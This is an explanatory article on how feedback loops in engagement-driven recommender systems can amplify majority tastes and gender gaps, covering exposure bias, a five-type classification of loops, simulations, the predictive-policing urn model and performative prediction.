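# Feedback loops in recommender systems and the amplification of majority views and gender stereotypes

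## How a recommender system learns from its own choices

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as posts in a social media feed, the next song, films on a home screen, or people and jobs on a professional network. Most such systems learn from engagement, which means recorded reactions such as clicks, likes, comments, shares and viewing time. Users can react only to what the system has shown them, so its past choices affect the data it later learns from. This is a feedback loop, in which a system's decisions change the people, data or outcomes on which it bases later decisions.

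Critics of engagement-driven recommendation argue that the feedback loop amplifies majority tastes and viewpoints, pushes women's work down the rankings and spreads gender stereotypes. These are empirical claims about particular systems, and the evidence is mixed. Some loops reduce bias, and some engagement rankings favour small, intense groups over the majority.

### One round of recommendation

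The social network X, formerly Twitter, has published much of the code behind its feed. Bekavac and Mayer (2026), in *A Code-Level Audit of X*, followed that code backwards from the finished timeline to its sources. When a user opens the "For You" timeline, the system gathers about 1,700 candidate posts, some from accounts the user follows and others from strangers. It drops duplicates, posts older than 48 hours and posts the user has already seen. A model then predicts, for each remaining post, the probability of 15 reactions, among them a like, a reply and a repost. The post's score is a weighted sum:

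score = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + w₁₅p₁₅

Here p is the predicted probability of a reaction and w is the value the company attaches to it. Suppose, for illustration, that a like has a weight of 1 and a reply has a weight of 10. A post with a 10% chance of a like and a 2% chance of a reply scores 0.10 + 0.20 = 0.30. A post with a 20% chance of a like and no chance of a reply scores 0.20 and ranks lower, though it is twice as likely to be liked. The order of the feed therefore depends on predictions that may be wrong and on weights that the company sets as a business decision. X keeps its real weights private, and in its public code they all default to zero.

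Further multipliers adjust the score. With the code's default settings, a reply by someone the user does not follow keeps 0.75 × 0.75, or about 56%, of its score. The system then filters the ranked posts again, merges them with adverts and other modules, and displays the result.

The user then likes some posts, lingers on others and scrolls past the rest, and the platform logs these reactions. The log extends the user's history, which the model uses the next time that user opens the app. Earlier recommendations have already shaped that history, as Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*. Engineers also use the log to retrain the model, so its training data include responses to its own recommendations.

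### Collaborative filtering

The classic way to make these predictions is collaborative filtering, which predicts what a user will like from the behaviour of users with similar histories. It needs no information about the items themselves. In this invented example, a blank means only that the log contains no reaction.

| | Film A | Film B | Film C | Film D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | liked | liked | | |
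| Ben | liked | liked | | |
| Chloe | | liked | liked | |
| Dev | | | liked | liked |

A simple recommender can measure the similarity of two users by counting the films they both liked. It then scores a new film for a user by adding up that user's similarity to everyone who liked it. Ana has two liked films in common with Ben, one with Chloe and none with Dev. Film C scores 1 for her because Chloe liked it, and film D scores 0, so the system shows her film C. Ben liked the same films as Ana, so he gets film C too. Dev gets film B because Chloe liked it and he has a liked film in common with her.

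Chloe has exactly one film in common with each of the other three, so she resembles Dev as much as Ana or Ben. Film A still beats film D by 2 to 1, because two people liked A and only one liked D. If everyone likes what they receive, film A now has three likes and films B and C have four each. Film D still has one, and nobody except Dev has had a chance to watch it. This small catalogue runs out after one round, but in a catalogue of thousands the system can recommend another well-liked film instead of D next time too.

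De Pasquale, Dean and Frasca (2026), in *Recommender Systems as Control Systems*, describe how the field moved from counting neighbours to matrix factorisation, which became dominant around the Netflix Prize, a contest in predicting film ratings. Matrix factorisation gives each user u a list of numbers p_u and each item i a list q_i, typically 20 to 100 numbers long, and predicts the score by multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up:

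s(u,i) = p_u · q_i

The training procedure adjusts the numbers until the predictions fit the recorded reactions as well as possible. Large platforms now use neural networks to produce the two lists, but the results still depend on the recorded reactions. A film with a single like gives the procedure very little data to fit.

### Why the log is a biased record

Chen and colleagues stress in the survey *Bias and Debias in Recommender System* (2020) that the data platforms log are observational, not experimental. An experiment to learn people's tastes would show them items at random, but platforms do not collect their logs this way. When a user has not clicked on an item, they may have seen it and passed it over, or the system may never have displayed it. Researchers call the resulting distortion exposure bias.

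In *Fairness in Information Access Systems* (2021), Ekstrand and colleagues compare recommender systems to banks making loans. A bank finds out which borrowers default but not which rejected applicants would have repaid, so it cannot discover the loans it should have made. Similarly, a recommender collects evidence that it overrated some of the items it showed, but no evidence that it wrongly left others out.

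Users look at the top of a list more than the bottom, so items in high positions get more clicks regardless of what they are. In a common formula for this position bias, which *Reducing Popularity Influence by Addressing Position Bias* (2024) also uses, the chance that a user notices position k is proportional to k^(−β), where a larger β means that attention falls more steeply. If β = 1 and all of 1,000 listeners notice the song in first place, only 200 notice the song in fifth place. If the two songs are equally good and one in ten listeners who notice a song plays it, the song in first place gets 100 plays and the one in fifth gets 20. A model fitted to raw plays will rate the top song five times as highly and keep it at the top. Dividing each song's plays by the number of listeners who noticed it gives the two songs equal ratings, provided the company can estimate that number. This correction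 doesn't work for a song that nobody noticed, because it has no plays to adjust.

Whether a user chooses an item also depends on what else is in the list. *A Non-Parametric Choice Model That Learns How Users Choose Between Recommended Options* (2025) treats this competition as a separate source of exposure bias. Some items regularly appear next to popular alternatives and others next to unpopular ones, so items shown equally often may not have the same chance of being chosen. Even an accurate record of a user's reaction doesn't show the reason for it. Trattner (2026), in *You’ve Changed. Shouldn’t Your Algorithm?*, observes that people may finish a video because they enjoy it, because it frightens them or because they want to check whether it is true. Watch time alone cannot reliably distinguish these reasons.

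### Inherited, added and accumulated bias

People often use "algorithmic bias" for three different things, which call for different measurements. For example, women might have recorded half of the songs on a music service but receive 30% of the logged plays. If the recommender gives women 30% of its slots, it inherits the gap from the data. If it gives them 25%, the model or the ranking has added five percentage points to the gap in a single round. If their share then falls to 15% over ten retrainings, bias has accumulated over rounds. Detecting inherited bias requires comparing the log with something outside it. Detecting added bias requires comparing the recommendations with the log, and detecting accumulated bias requires comparing later rounds with earlier ones.

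More accurate prediction removes only some of the added bias. De Pasquale and colleagues argue that exposure would stay unequal even if every score were correct, because ranking turns small differences in score into large differences in visibility. On the attention curve above, a song that scores 0.51 and ranks first gets twice the attention of a song that scores 0.50 and ranks second.

De Pasquale and colleagues also hold that the loop intensifies every kind of bias they list, including popularity bias, the tendency to recommend already popular items more than users' tastes warrant. This is plausible in general, but confirming it for a given system takes more than one round of data, and most published tests use only one. Stoecker, Bayer and Weber (2025), in *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, cite an earlier survey in which 115 of 127 studies relied on offline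 tests that ignored model updates. They screened 347 papers and found only 24 that tested a remedy in a simulation or live system with repeated updates. Much of the literature can therefore provide evidence of inherited and added bias, but little direct evidence of whether bias grows, which may also depend on which of five types of loop is at work.

### Amplified compared with what?

Amplification means that a system gives something more exposure, or produces more bias, than some baseline would. The philosopher Seth Lazar points out in *Lecture II* (2024) that whether something counts as amplified depends heavily on the baseline chosen. A noticeboard outside a village shop, for example, amplifies every notice on it if the baseline is no board at all.

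*Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár et al., 2021) compared users who had ranked feeds with a control group whose feeds were in reverse-chronological order. Its amplification ratio is 0% when a set of tweets reaches the same proportion of both groups, and 50% when users with the ranked feed are 50% more likely to encounter one of the tweets. The ratio can also be calculated for shares of a feed, by dividing the share under the recommender by the share under the baseline and subtracting one. The calculation below does this for the first round of the imaginary music service, when women get 25% of the recommended slots.

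| Baseline | Women's share under the baseline | Verdict on a 25% share |
|---|---|---|
| Input data (logged plays) | 30% | reduced by 17% |
| Chronological feed (newest songs from artists the listener follows) | 20% | amplified by 25% |
| Stated preferences (what listeners say they want) | 25% | no change |
| Share of the population | 50% | reduced by 50% |

All four verdicts are correct, because they answer different questions.

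Comparing recommendations with the input data shows what the model adds, but it treats the log as a neutral starting point. This baseline can also produce odd results. *Datasets for Navigating Sensitive Topics in Recommendation Systems* (2025) compared the share of recommended works carrying content warnings with the share in each user's own history. On one dataset, a program that picked works at random amplified sensitive content the most, and a personalised model amplified it the least. Random choice has no preference for such content, so these users' histories probably held a smaller share of it than the catalogue did.

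Comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one separates the effect of ranking from the user's own choice of whom to follow. Morosini and colleagues made this comparison from outside the company, using 1,120 AI-run test accounts that read both feeds on X. However, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, warn that users tend to follow accounts that the ranked feed has shown them, so the algorithm gradually affects the chronological feed too. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, adds that people who post learn from ranking which content spreads, which changes the material available to everybody. Where both feeds have drifted in the same direction, the difference between them understates the algorithm's effect.

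Auditors also construct their own baselines. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compared what left- and right-leaning test accounts saw on X with what politically balanced accounts saw. *Dynamics of Algorithmic Content Amplification on TikTok* (2025) used as one baseline the rate at which matching videos appeared before the feed had noticeably adapted to the test account.

A company that measures usage and a researcher who surveys users could reach opposite conclusions about the same political content. Twitter's internal experiments found that people spent more time on the platform with the ranked feed. Milli and colleagues collected tweets from the ranked and chronological feeds of 806 Twitter users and asked whether they wanted to see tweets like these. Users rated the ranked feed slightly higher overall, by 0.06 standard deviations, but rated its political tweets 0.18 standard deviations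 lower than those in the chronological feed.

Using population shares as the baseline requires a moral assumption as well as a measurement. Ekstrand and colleagues call this assumption "we're all equal", which holds that the groups do not differ in any way relevant to the task, so a systematic gap should be corrected. Even if we accept that assumption, much of the gap may have arisen before the recommender made any recommendations, for instance in who got a recording contract. An auditor should state the baseline before looking at the results, because with four to choose from it is easy to find one that supports the answer the auditor prefers.

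### Whose majority, and which harm

A recommender fits the interactions in its log, so "majority" here means a majority of recorded interactions, which need not come from a majority of people. Suppose ten enthusiasts click 100 times each and ninety casual users click five times each. The enthusiasts are 10% of the users but supply 1,000 of the 1,450 clicks, or 69%. Likewise, women may be half of a population but a small minority in a particular site's log. A model that minimises its average error over the log will serve whoever supplies most of it. Ekstrand and colleagues note that the average error can even fall when badly served users leave.

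The same authors distinguish between the consumers who use a system, the providers whose items it ranks, and the subjects whom the items depict. Each group corresponds to a different harm.

Minority users are consumers, and they are served poorly when they get recommendations that suit somebody else. Click counts can hide this harm, since people click on the best of what they get and never see the list they would have preferred. Women who make music, write books or look for work through an online profile are providers, and they stand to lose exposure, meaning how often and how high in the list their work appears. Women as a group are also subjects. An image search for "CEO" that returns mostly white men gives everyone who sees it a false picture of who runs companies, even though no particular woman loses a sale.

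Fixing one of these harms may leave the others in place. A service could give women creators half of all exposure by alternating lists full of women with lists full of men, which might be fair to the creators over a month. This would not work for the image search, where each person may see only one list. A fair share for women creators also does not ensure that promoted items are free of stereotypes, or that users with unusual tastes find anything they like.

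## Working out which feedback loop a system has

If folk music's share of plays on a music service falls every month, folk fans may be leaving, their tastes may be changing, or the service may have stopped collecting evidence about them. The service's play log could look much the same in each case. In *A Classification of Feedback Loops and Their Relation to Biases*, Pagan, Baumann and colleagues (2023) separate such cases by which part of the decision process a recommendation changes. They distinguish five loops and link each to a kind of bias it can affect.

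### The decision pipeline

The classification starts from a chain of steps that applies to loans, college admissions and recommendations. For example, a video service has to decide whether to recommend a cooking video.

A sampling process s brings a person i from the wider population into the system, for example when she opens the app. She has an underlying trait θ (theta), here how much she likes cooking videos. The service wants to know θ but cannot observe it. It can observe features x, such as the share of recommended cooking videos she has clicked on in the past, and later an outcome y, such as whether she clicks on a new cooking video. Both are imperfect stand-ins for θ. A model f uses x to predict the outcome, and a rule turns this prediction ŷ into a decision d. A simple rule recommends the new video (d = 1) if ŷ is above 0.5 and otherwise leaves it out (d = 0).

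population → person i → trait θ → features x → prediction ŷ → decision d

The outcome y also depends on θ. Once the service has observed y, the pair (x, y) may be added to the data set (X, Y) that engineers use to retrain the model.

A system is open-loop if the decision changes nothing earlier in the chain. It has a feedback loop if the decision affects the sampling of people, the trait, the features, the outcome or the model's training data. The classification has a separate loop for each of these five. The prediction step has no loop because it only applies f to new inputs.

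### Five loops and the biases they affect

A sampling loop changes who uses the system. Pagan and colleagues give the example of voice assistants that understand native speakers better than non-native ones. Non-native speakers who stop using the product no longer supply recordings, so later versions learn mostly from native speakers and may serve everyone else even worse. Users of a video service who rarely see anything they like may also leave. De Pasquale and colleagues note that groups whose tastes the model predicts less accurately get less relevant recommendations and engage less, so even those who stay may supply less data. Sampling loops affect representation bias, which occurs when the data under-represent part of the population the system serves.

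An individual loop changes the person, as when a news recommender's choice of articles shifts a reader's opinion on a political issue. This loop affects historical bias, where the data describe the world accurately but earlier unfair treatment has shaped that world. A girl whose feed never includes programming videos may end up less interested in programming than she would otherwise have been. The service may then measure her interest correctly, so checking the accuracy of its data will not reveal the problem.

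A feature loop changes only what the system observes about a person. For example, the time someone spends watching cooking videos depends on how many the service shows her, even if her interest in cooking stays the same. The loop affects measurement bias, where the recorded feature reflects the true trait less accurately for some people or groups than for others.

A model loop changes the training data. The service adds a pair (x, y) to its data only if it recommended the item, which creates the exposure bias described earlier. Retraining by itself does not create this loop. If the service could record the outcome and add the pair whether or not it recommended the item, the data would still grow, but the service's decisions would not determine which pairs were added. Like sampling loops, model loops affect representation bias. They can also distort testing because, as Stoecker and colleagues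 point out, feedback on recommended items may enter the test set too. The company then tests the model on items the model recommended, and may never discover how badly it performs on the rest.

An outcome loop changes the recorded reaction. Someone may watch a video because it started automatically at the top of her feed, even though she would have ignored it further down. This becomes a loop only if the service reuses the reaction, for instance as training data. The position bias described earlier can create an outcome loop in this way. Outcome loops affect measurement bias, because the click or view overstates or understates the person's interest.

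The table below gives a question an assessor could ask about each loop and the data that would help to answer it.

| Loop | Question | Data |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Do poor recommendations make some groups leave, use the service less or never join? | Sign-ups, visits and departures by group, ideally from an experiment that varies the quality of recommendations at random |
| Individual | Do recommendations change what people want, as well as what they watch? | Repeated surveys of tastes, from an experiment that gives users different feeds at random |
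| Feature | Do the model's inputs depend on what the service showed earlier? | Definitions of the inputs, and a comparison of the inputs with surveyed tastes for each group |
| Model | Does the decision to recommend an item determine whether a reaction to it enters the training or test data? | The code that builds the data sets, the log of items shown, and reactions to a small random sample of items |
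| Outcome | Would the same person have reacted differently if the service had presented the item differently? | Reactions to the same items in positions that the service swaps at random |

A company can often establish from its own code that it has a feature or model loop, but not how much harm the loop does. The other three depend on how people respond, so the company needs experiments, or at least surveys. Click logs alone are rarely enough to identify them. If someone watches more cooking videos after the service recommends more of them, she may have grown fonder of cooking, autoplay may have started videos she didn't want, or she may just have had more chances to watch. Pagan and colleagues observe that individual and outcome loops both change what people consume, but only an individual loop changes their preferences.

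### When people respond strategically

In an adversarial loop, the people subject to a decision act strategically to get a better one. Their aims differ from those of whoever runs the system, but they aren't necessarily malicious. Their actions affect the system through one of the five routes above, and an assessor has to work out which. Pagan and colleagues use the example of a college that publishes its admission rule. Applicants who become better prepared for college create an adversarial individual loop, while those who train for the entrance test without becoming better prepared create an adversarial feature loop. These two loops are often hard to distinguish, and Pagan and colleagues find that many papers model a change in ability when they mean only a change in the score.

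Fybish and Susnjak (2026), in *When Predictions Shape Reality*, equate adversarial loops with strategic classification, an established field that studies how people adjust their behaviour or data to suit a classifier. Their example is a hospital patient who exaggerates symptoms because "high-risk" patients get extra follow-up care.

On a media platform, creators have the strongest reason to behave like this. De Pasquale and colleagues note that the rewards for early engagement help explain click farms and bots. A musician can write catchier songs, which changes the work itself, or buy fake plays, which changes only the record of its popularity. Users can also take "algorithmic collective action", in which a group coordinates changes to its own data to steer a model that will train on them. This is an adversarial model loop. An assessor should identify such behaviour before anyone chooses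 a remedy, because people who adapted to the old ranking will probably adapt to the new one.

### Why the sign of a loop says little

A system can have several feedback loops at once. A lending decision may change an applicant's ability to repay, her credit score, whether she repays this loan, which cases enter the lender's data and who applies next. Which of these effects occur depends on what causes what in that setting. Loops that run together may also behave differently from any one of them alone.

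People often call feedback loops positive or negative for simplicity. In systems theory, a positive loop amplifies the effect of an input and a negative loop dampens it. Elsewhere, the words can mean desirable and undesirable. Pagan and colleagues cite a survey that uses "negative" for a loop in which prison reduces people's access to finance and so increases reoffending.

Even in the technical sense, a loop's sign does not determine its long-run behavior. Positive feedback guarantees instability only in linear systems, where effects stay proportional to their causes. Many real loops have limits; a song's share of exposure, for instance, cannot exceed 100%. Negative feedback can also be unstable. Suppose a service shows less of a topic when users tire of it and more when they miss it. If its data are always a week old, it may swing between showing too much and too little.

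Pagan and colleagues therefore ask whether the whole system settles, and whether the state it settles in is desirable. *FairSense* (2025), a framework for simulating long-term fairness, still associates dampening loops with stability and amplifying loops with divergence. An assessor who relies on this shorthand could mistake a stable system for a fair one.

### A simulation with two groups of users

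Pagan and colleagues simulated each loop separately on an imaginary platform with 1,000 users and a single item. Each user's interest in the item, θ, lies between 0 and 1. In four of the five runs, θ initially averages 0.7 in group 1 and 0.3 in group 2, with a standard deviation of 0.15 in both. The platform predicts clicks from past clicks, without using group membership. It recommends the item if the prediction is above 0.5, and retrains after each round.

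In the sampling run, 496 users start in group 1 and 504 in group 2. Users who don't get the recommendation leave, and a newcomer replaces each of them. The probability that the newcomer belongs to group 1 equals that group's current share of users, on the assumption that people attract others like themselves. After 10,000 steps, group 2 has shrunk to 89 users, and it stays at about that size.

Much of this fall comes from the starting numbers. If interests follow a bell curve, about 91% of group 1 but 9% of group 2 begin above 0.5, so most of the early departures come from group 2. Each time a group 1 user fills one of these places, the next newcomer becomes more likely to come from group 1. The groups were almost equal in size at the start, so the loop did not amplify an existing imbalance. By the end, the remaining users in both groups like the item, so a survey of current users would give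 the platform little reason to worry.

In the individual run, each user's new interest is a weighted average of the old interest and the recommendation. Suppose the recommendation has a weight of 10% and counts as 1 if the user gets it and 0 if not. A user at 0.6 who gets it moves to 0.64, and a user at 0.4 who doesn't moves to 0.36. Over many rounds interests polarise, until group 1 has a very high average and group 2 a very low one. This result follows almost directly from the assumption that getting the recommendation always raises interest and not getting it always lowers interest.

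The feature run starts with both groups having an average interest of 0.5, but the platform's records understate group 2's interest by 0.2. As the platform updates its records with accurate new information, this measurement bias shrinks to about zero after 50,000 steps. The feedback loop could remove this bias only because accurate information about group 2 kept arriving, which might not happen on a platform that had stopped showing them the item.

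For the model run, Pagan and colleagues made the initial training data so noisy that the model predicts 0.5 for everyone. The platform then adds data only about users who got the recommendation. The average prediction error for group 1 soon approaches zero, while predictions for group 2 become accurate only in the long run. They improve because a few atypical members of group 2 have a recorded interest above 0.5, get the item and supply the missing data. Pagan and colleagues attribute these high values to noise in the recorded interests, but the settings they list for this run include no such noise, so the values may instead come from natural variation within the group.

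In the outcome run, recommending the item raises the probability of a click by 20% and withholding it lowers the probability by 20%. The predictions start out unbiased, but after about 10,000 steps they settle at roughly 0.2 above true interest for group 1 and 0.2 below it for group 2. The model still predicts clicks well, because the clicks have moved away from people's interests too. A standard accuracy test compares predictions with clicks, so it would not detect this error.

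### What the simulation and the scheme leave out

These runs show what each loop can do under the stated assumptions. Those assumptions are strong, so the figures of 89 users and 0.2 are not forecasts for any real service. Few real users leave a service because it failed to recommend one item, and some people look for what their feed leaves out. Because the platform has only one item, group 2 can never receive something it would like better, and popular items cannot crowd out niche ones. Group 2 is also not a minority until the sampling loop makes it one, so the simulation does not test whether a group loses out merely because it is small. Each run contains only one loop, so the runs don't show what happens when loops are combined.

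Pagan and colleagues call their five types complete only for the examples they found in the literature. Their search began with four papers, produced 75 candidates and ended with 27 that they could classify. An earlier version of their study covered 24 papers and had no example of an adversarial model loop, but one of the three papers added later, on collective action, provided one. This example fit the scheme without a new category, which is some evidence for the scheme, but 27 papers are still a small test. Only four of the 27 mention recommendation or personalisation in their titles.

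The person in the recommender example is a user, but a woman who makes music is a provider. To judge how a system treats her work, an assessor can draw a second pipeline in which i is the musician, θ is the quality of her songs, x is their past plays and d is the exposure they get. Low exposure might then reduce her play counts, which is a feature loop, or persuade her to stop releasing music, which is a sampling loop.

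De Pasquale, who helped develop the original classification, has since extended the analysis with colleagues. They treat users, creators and the recommender as three connected systems. Each system has an internal state, such as a user's tastes, and an output, such as the user's clicks, and recommended content can change both. Besides the individual and sampling loops among users, the analysis covers a loop among creators in which early engagement leads to promotion, which leads to more engagement.

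### Direct, hidden and emergent effects

Pagan's pipeline also contains only one decision-maker. An older distinction between direct and hidden loops, from *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* by Sculley, Holt and colleagues at Google, helps to fill this gap. In a direct loop, a model influences the selection of its own future training data, which corresponds closely to the model loop. In a hidden loop, two systems influence each other through the world. For example, one program may choose the products on a web page while another chooses the reviews beside them. Improving the product program can change how often people click on the reviews, which changes the review program's data even though nobody has touched its code.

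A hidden loop can connect systems run by different companies, such as two investment firms whose models respond to each other's trades. Someone assessing a video feed should therefore list the other systems that learn from the same people, such as search, notifications and adverts. Sculley and colleagues warn that loops are harder to detect when they work gradually, as they may if a company rarely updates its models.

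*A Broader View on Bias in Automated Decision-Making* (Dobbe, Dean and colleagues, 2018) draws on Batya Friedman and Helen Nissenbaum's three categories of bias: pre-existing, technical and emergent. These correspond roughly to the inherited, added and accumulated bias described earlier. In Friedman's account, emergent bias appears only once real people use a system, because knowledge, the user population or cultural values have changed. Dobbe and colleagues treat it as a product of feedback, for example when clicks and likes update an algorithm. Friedman's definition is wider because it includes the effects of social changes unrelated to the software.

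This position paper reports no experiment, but it warns auditors that two systems can produce identical statistics at one moment and still call for different judgements about fairness. Suppose women get 30% of exposure on each of two services. On one, women record 30% of the songs. On the other, they once recorded half, but many gave up after years of low exposure. An auditor can distinguish the two services only with evidence about causes or changes over time.

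Later work has added distinctions that apply across the five types. Fybish and Susnjak separate self-fulfilling loops from self-negating ones. Suppose a service predicts that someone will like cooking videos and shows her a large number of them. The prediction helps to fulfil itself if the videos lead her to take up cooking, and negates itself if they bore her.

*A Mathematical Model of the Hidden Feedback Loop Effect* (Veprikov, Afanasyev and Khritankov, 2024) uses "hidden" more broadly than Sculley and colleagues do, for unintended loops in which a model comes to learn from its own predictions. It associates a positive loop with people relying heavily on the predictions and following them closely. In the paper's model, such a loop can make prediction errors shrink towards zero. The experiments used only two synthetic data sets, but the result gives assessors a reason to be careful with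 rising accuracy, because it may mean that people are conforming to the predictions.

### Classifying one video feed

In this invented example, a short-video service has 80,000 users who mainly like football and 20,000 who mainly like folk music. Folk music's share of viewing is falling, and the company wants to know which feedback loops its system has.

The assessor first reads the code and finds that the service retrains its model each night on watch times for the videos it showed. It has no data on the videos it left out, so there is a model loop. The main input is each user's viewing time per topic over the past 30 days, which depends on earlier recommendations, so there is also a feature loop. To find out whether the inputs are biased, the assessor surveys 500 football fans and 500 folk music fans. The football fans want football to make up 60% of their viewing, and it makes up 62% of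 their recorded viewing. The folk fans want 60% folk music, but it makes up only 35% of their recorded viewing. The model's inputs therefore understate the minority's interest and represent the majority's quite accurately.

Next, the service swaps the first two videos in a random 1% of sessions. Viewers finish the same videos 30% of the time in first place and 20% of the time in second place. The nightly training uses these watch times without correcting for position, so the service also has an outcome loop.

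After three months, 70% of new football fans but only 55% of new folk fans still use the app. This gap does not prove a sampling loop, because folk fans may leave for other reasons. The company therefore gives a random half of the next group of new folk fans a feed with more folk music. After three months, 67% of these users still use the app, compared with 55% of the other half. Recommendations therefore affect who stays, and the app collects no further data from people who leave.

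Testing for an individual loop takes longer. After six months the assessor asks both halves how much they like folk music, including people who have left, because those who stayed may be unusually keen or tolerant. The average answers are almost the same, which is some evidence against an individual loop, although six months may be too short for tastes to change.

The assessor also looks at the creators. Some folk musicians have started opening their videos with football clips, which keeps football fans watching a few seconds longer. When the assessor draws the pipeline for creators, this is an adversarial feature loop, because the recorded watch time rises while the music stays the same.

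## Working out whether a loop settles or runs away

A company that knows which loops its service has still needs to work out whether they settle or run away. Folk music's falling share of plays, for example, might level off at 15% or shrink to almost nothing. Most of the mathematics on this question uses one ratio, which is the size of a gap after a round divided by its size before. The gap might be the difference between two groups' shares. If this multiplier stays below 1, the gap shrinks and the loop settles, but if it stays above 1, the gap grows until something stops it.

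### Police patrols and an urn of coloured balls

*Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends police to the places with the most recorded crime. In its simplest model, one officer covers two neighbourhoods, A and B. An urn holds a red ball for each recorded crime in A and a black ball for each one in B. Every day the software draws a ball at random, puts it back and sends the officer to the matching neighbourhood. If she finds a crime there, the software adds another ball of that colour. It records nothing from the neighbourhood she did not visit, so this is a model loop.

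If she has a 10% chance of finding a crime in either place, an accurate system would end up dividing her time equally. In the urn, the share of red balls instead settles at a random level, which follows a beta distribution set by the starting balls. If the urn starts with one ball of each colour, every final share from 0% to 100% is equally likely. If it starts with ten of each, the final share averages 50%, with a standard deviation of 11 percentage points. The multiplier here is 1 on average, so the process neither corrects nor enlarges an early imbalance.

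If the chance is 10% in A and 11% in B, patrols in proportion to crime would spend 47.6% of their time in A. But Ensign and colleagues prove that in the urn model the officer ends up going to B every time. They also ran the model with drug-use estimates for the two areas of Oakland, California, with the most recorded incidents. Based on those estimates, 56.7% of patrols should have gone to the first area, but the simulation moved towards sending all of them there.

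### The same model with two kinds of video

Imagine a service on which viewers click on 10% of the drama videos they see and 11% of the comedies. The service divides its recommendations in proportion to the clicks in its log. If it starts with 500 of each, drama gets 50 clicks and comedy 55, so drama's share of the next round is 50/105, or 47.6%. If the service uses only the latest round's clicks, drama's share s changes like this:

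next s = 0.10s / (0.10s + 0.11(1 − s))

The ratio of comedy to drama grows by a factor of 1.1 every round. The table compares this with a service that keeps every click, starts with 100 clicks for each kind and makes 1,000 recommendations a round.

| After round | Drama's share, latest clicks only | Drama's share, all clicks kept |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 48% | 49% |
| 3 | 43% | 48% |
| 10 | 28% | 46% |
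| 20 | 13% | 45% |
| 50 | 1% | 43% |

Drama's share falls toward zero in both columns, but the old clicks make it fall much more slowly in the second service, where comedy's click count has to grow roughly 2,000-fold before drama's share drops to a third. A loop can therefore run away in theory but change little over any period a company cares about. Training on more recent data can speed it up.

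Real recommenders differ from the urn in two ways. Many estimate click rates instead of counting clicks, so more exposure doesn't inflate the estimate: 50 clicks from 500 showings give the same 10% as 5 clicks from 50. A service that always shows whatever has the highest estimate would still drop drama at once, but the ranking rule alone would cause this, without a feedback loop. The urn also doesn't distinguish between users. If drama's clicks come from a minority who love it, a personalised service can show it to them even though comedy has the higher average click rate.

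### How the correction works

The urn goes wrong because the number of crimes on record depends on the number of visits as well as the crime rate. Ensign and colleagues' remedy is to draw a second ball whenever the officer finds a crime, and to add the new ball only if the second draw has the other colour. If red balls make up a share s of the urn, the chances of adding each colour are:

red: s × (crime rate in A) × (1 − s)
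black: (1 − s) × (crime rate in B) × s

Both expressions contain the factor s(1 − s), so the additions are proportional to the crime rates alone. If the officer spends 90% of her days in A, the software discards 90% of the crimes she finds there and 10% of those she finds in B. Weighting each crime in inverse proportion to how often she visits the area has the same effect. Survey statisticians have long used such weights when some people are more likely than others to enter a sample.

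The correction needs access only to the incoming data, not to the software's internals. Ensign and colleagues tested it on PredPol, a commercial policing system, in 300 simulated year-long runs. Without the correction, patrol shares varied widely between runs. With the correction, they fluctuated around the correct share, but were still very noisy.

Evidence that doesn't depend on the system's decisions also helps. In policing this means crimes that residents report, and on a video service it might mean searches. Suppose searches favour comedy over drama by the same 11 to 10, whatever the service recommends. Under the formula for reported crimes, drama settles at 46.4% of recommendations if searches have half the weight in the data, at 37.6% if they have a tenth and at 9% if they have a hundredth. Without any feedback it would get 47.6%. Independent evidence stops the runaway in this model,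 but it needs substantial weight to bring drama's share close to that figure.

All of this assumes that officers find crime at its true rate and that residents report it accurately. The equivalent assumption fails on platforms because clicks also depend on an item's position and on what appears beside it, so the correction would converge on the distorted click rates. The correction is also slow for anything the service rarely shows, because s(1 − s) at a 1% share is about a twenty-fifth of its value at 50%.

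### Popularity without a learning algorithm

The urn with equal crime rates implies that luck alone can separate equally good items. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested something close to this with real listeners. They invited 14,341 people, mostly from a website for teenagers, to listen to 48 unknown songs and download any they liked. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs, while the rest also saw how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers divided this second group at random into eight "worlds", each with its own download counts starting from zero, so they could watch the same market develop eight times.

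In the first of two experiments, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. Downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than among the people who chose independently, and a song's market share varied more between worlds than chance differences between independent groups would explain. The second experiment listed the songs in order of downloads, and both effects grew. Quality, measured by a song's share among independent listeners, still mattered, in that the best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible.

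This experiment used no personalisation. Showing download counts was enough to create the loop, and sorting songs by those counts made the outcome more unequal, so switching off personalisation would not by itself end this kind of loop. In the second experiment, the most downloaded songs were also at the top, so the effect of seeing the counts can't be separated from the effect of position. Salganik and colleagues point out that participants took part only once and couldn't discuss the songs, which probably weakened social influence compared with a real market.

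*Leading the Herd Astray*, a follow-up with 12,207 participants, reversed the popularity ranking so listeners saw false counts. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time.

### When retraining settles

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give general conditions under which repeated retraining settles. A prediction is performative if it affects the outcome it is about. For example, a bank that expects a customer to default may charge a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Perdomo and colleagues write θ for a model's parameters and D(θ) for the data that people produce once the model is in use. Each retraining fits the next model to the data produced under the last one:

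θₜ₊₁ = the θ with the lowest average loss on D(θₜ)

A model is performatively stable if retraining it on the data its own use produces returns the same model. Here is an example adapted from "Performative Prediction". A service predicts that football fans will click on a football video with probability 0.5 + θ, and it displays the video more prominently when the prediction is higher. Their true probability of clicking is 0.6 + 0.2θ. For people who dislike football, the predicted probability is 0.5 − θ and the true probability is 0.4 − 0.2θ.

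If θ starts at 0, 60% of fans click, so retraining sets θ to 0.1. Then 62% click, so θ becomes 0.12. The next retraining sets it to 0.124, and it settles at 0.125, where the predicted and actual rates are both 62.5%. The multiplier is 0.2, because each retraining leaves θ a fifth as far from 0.125 as it was before.

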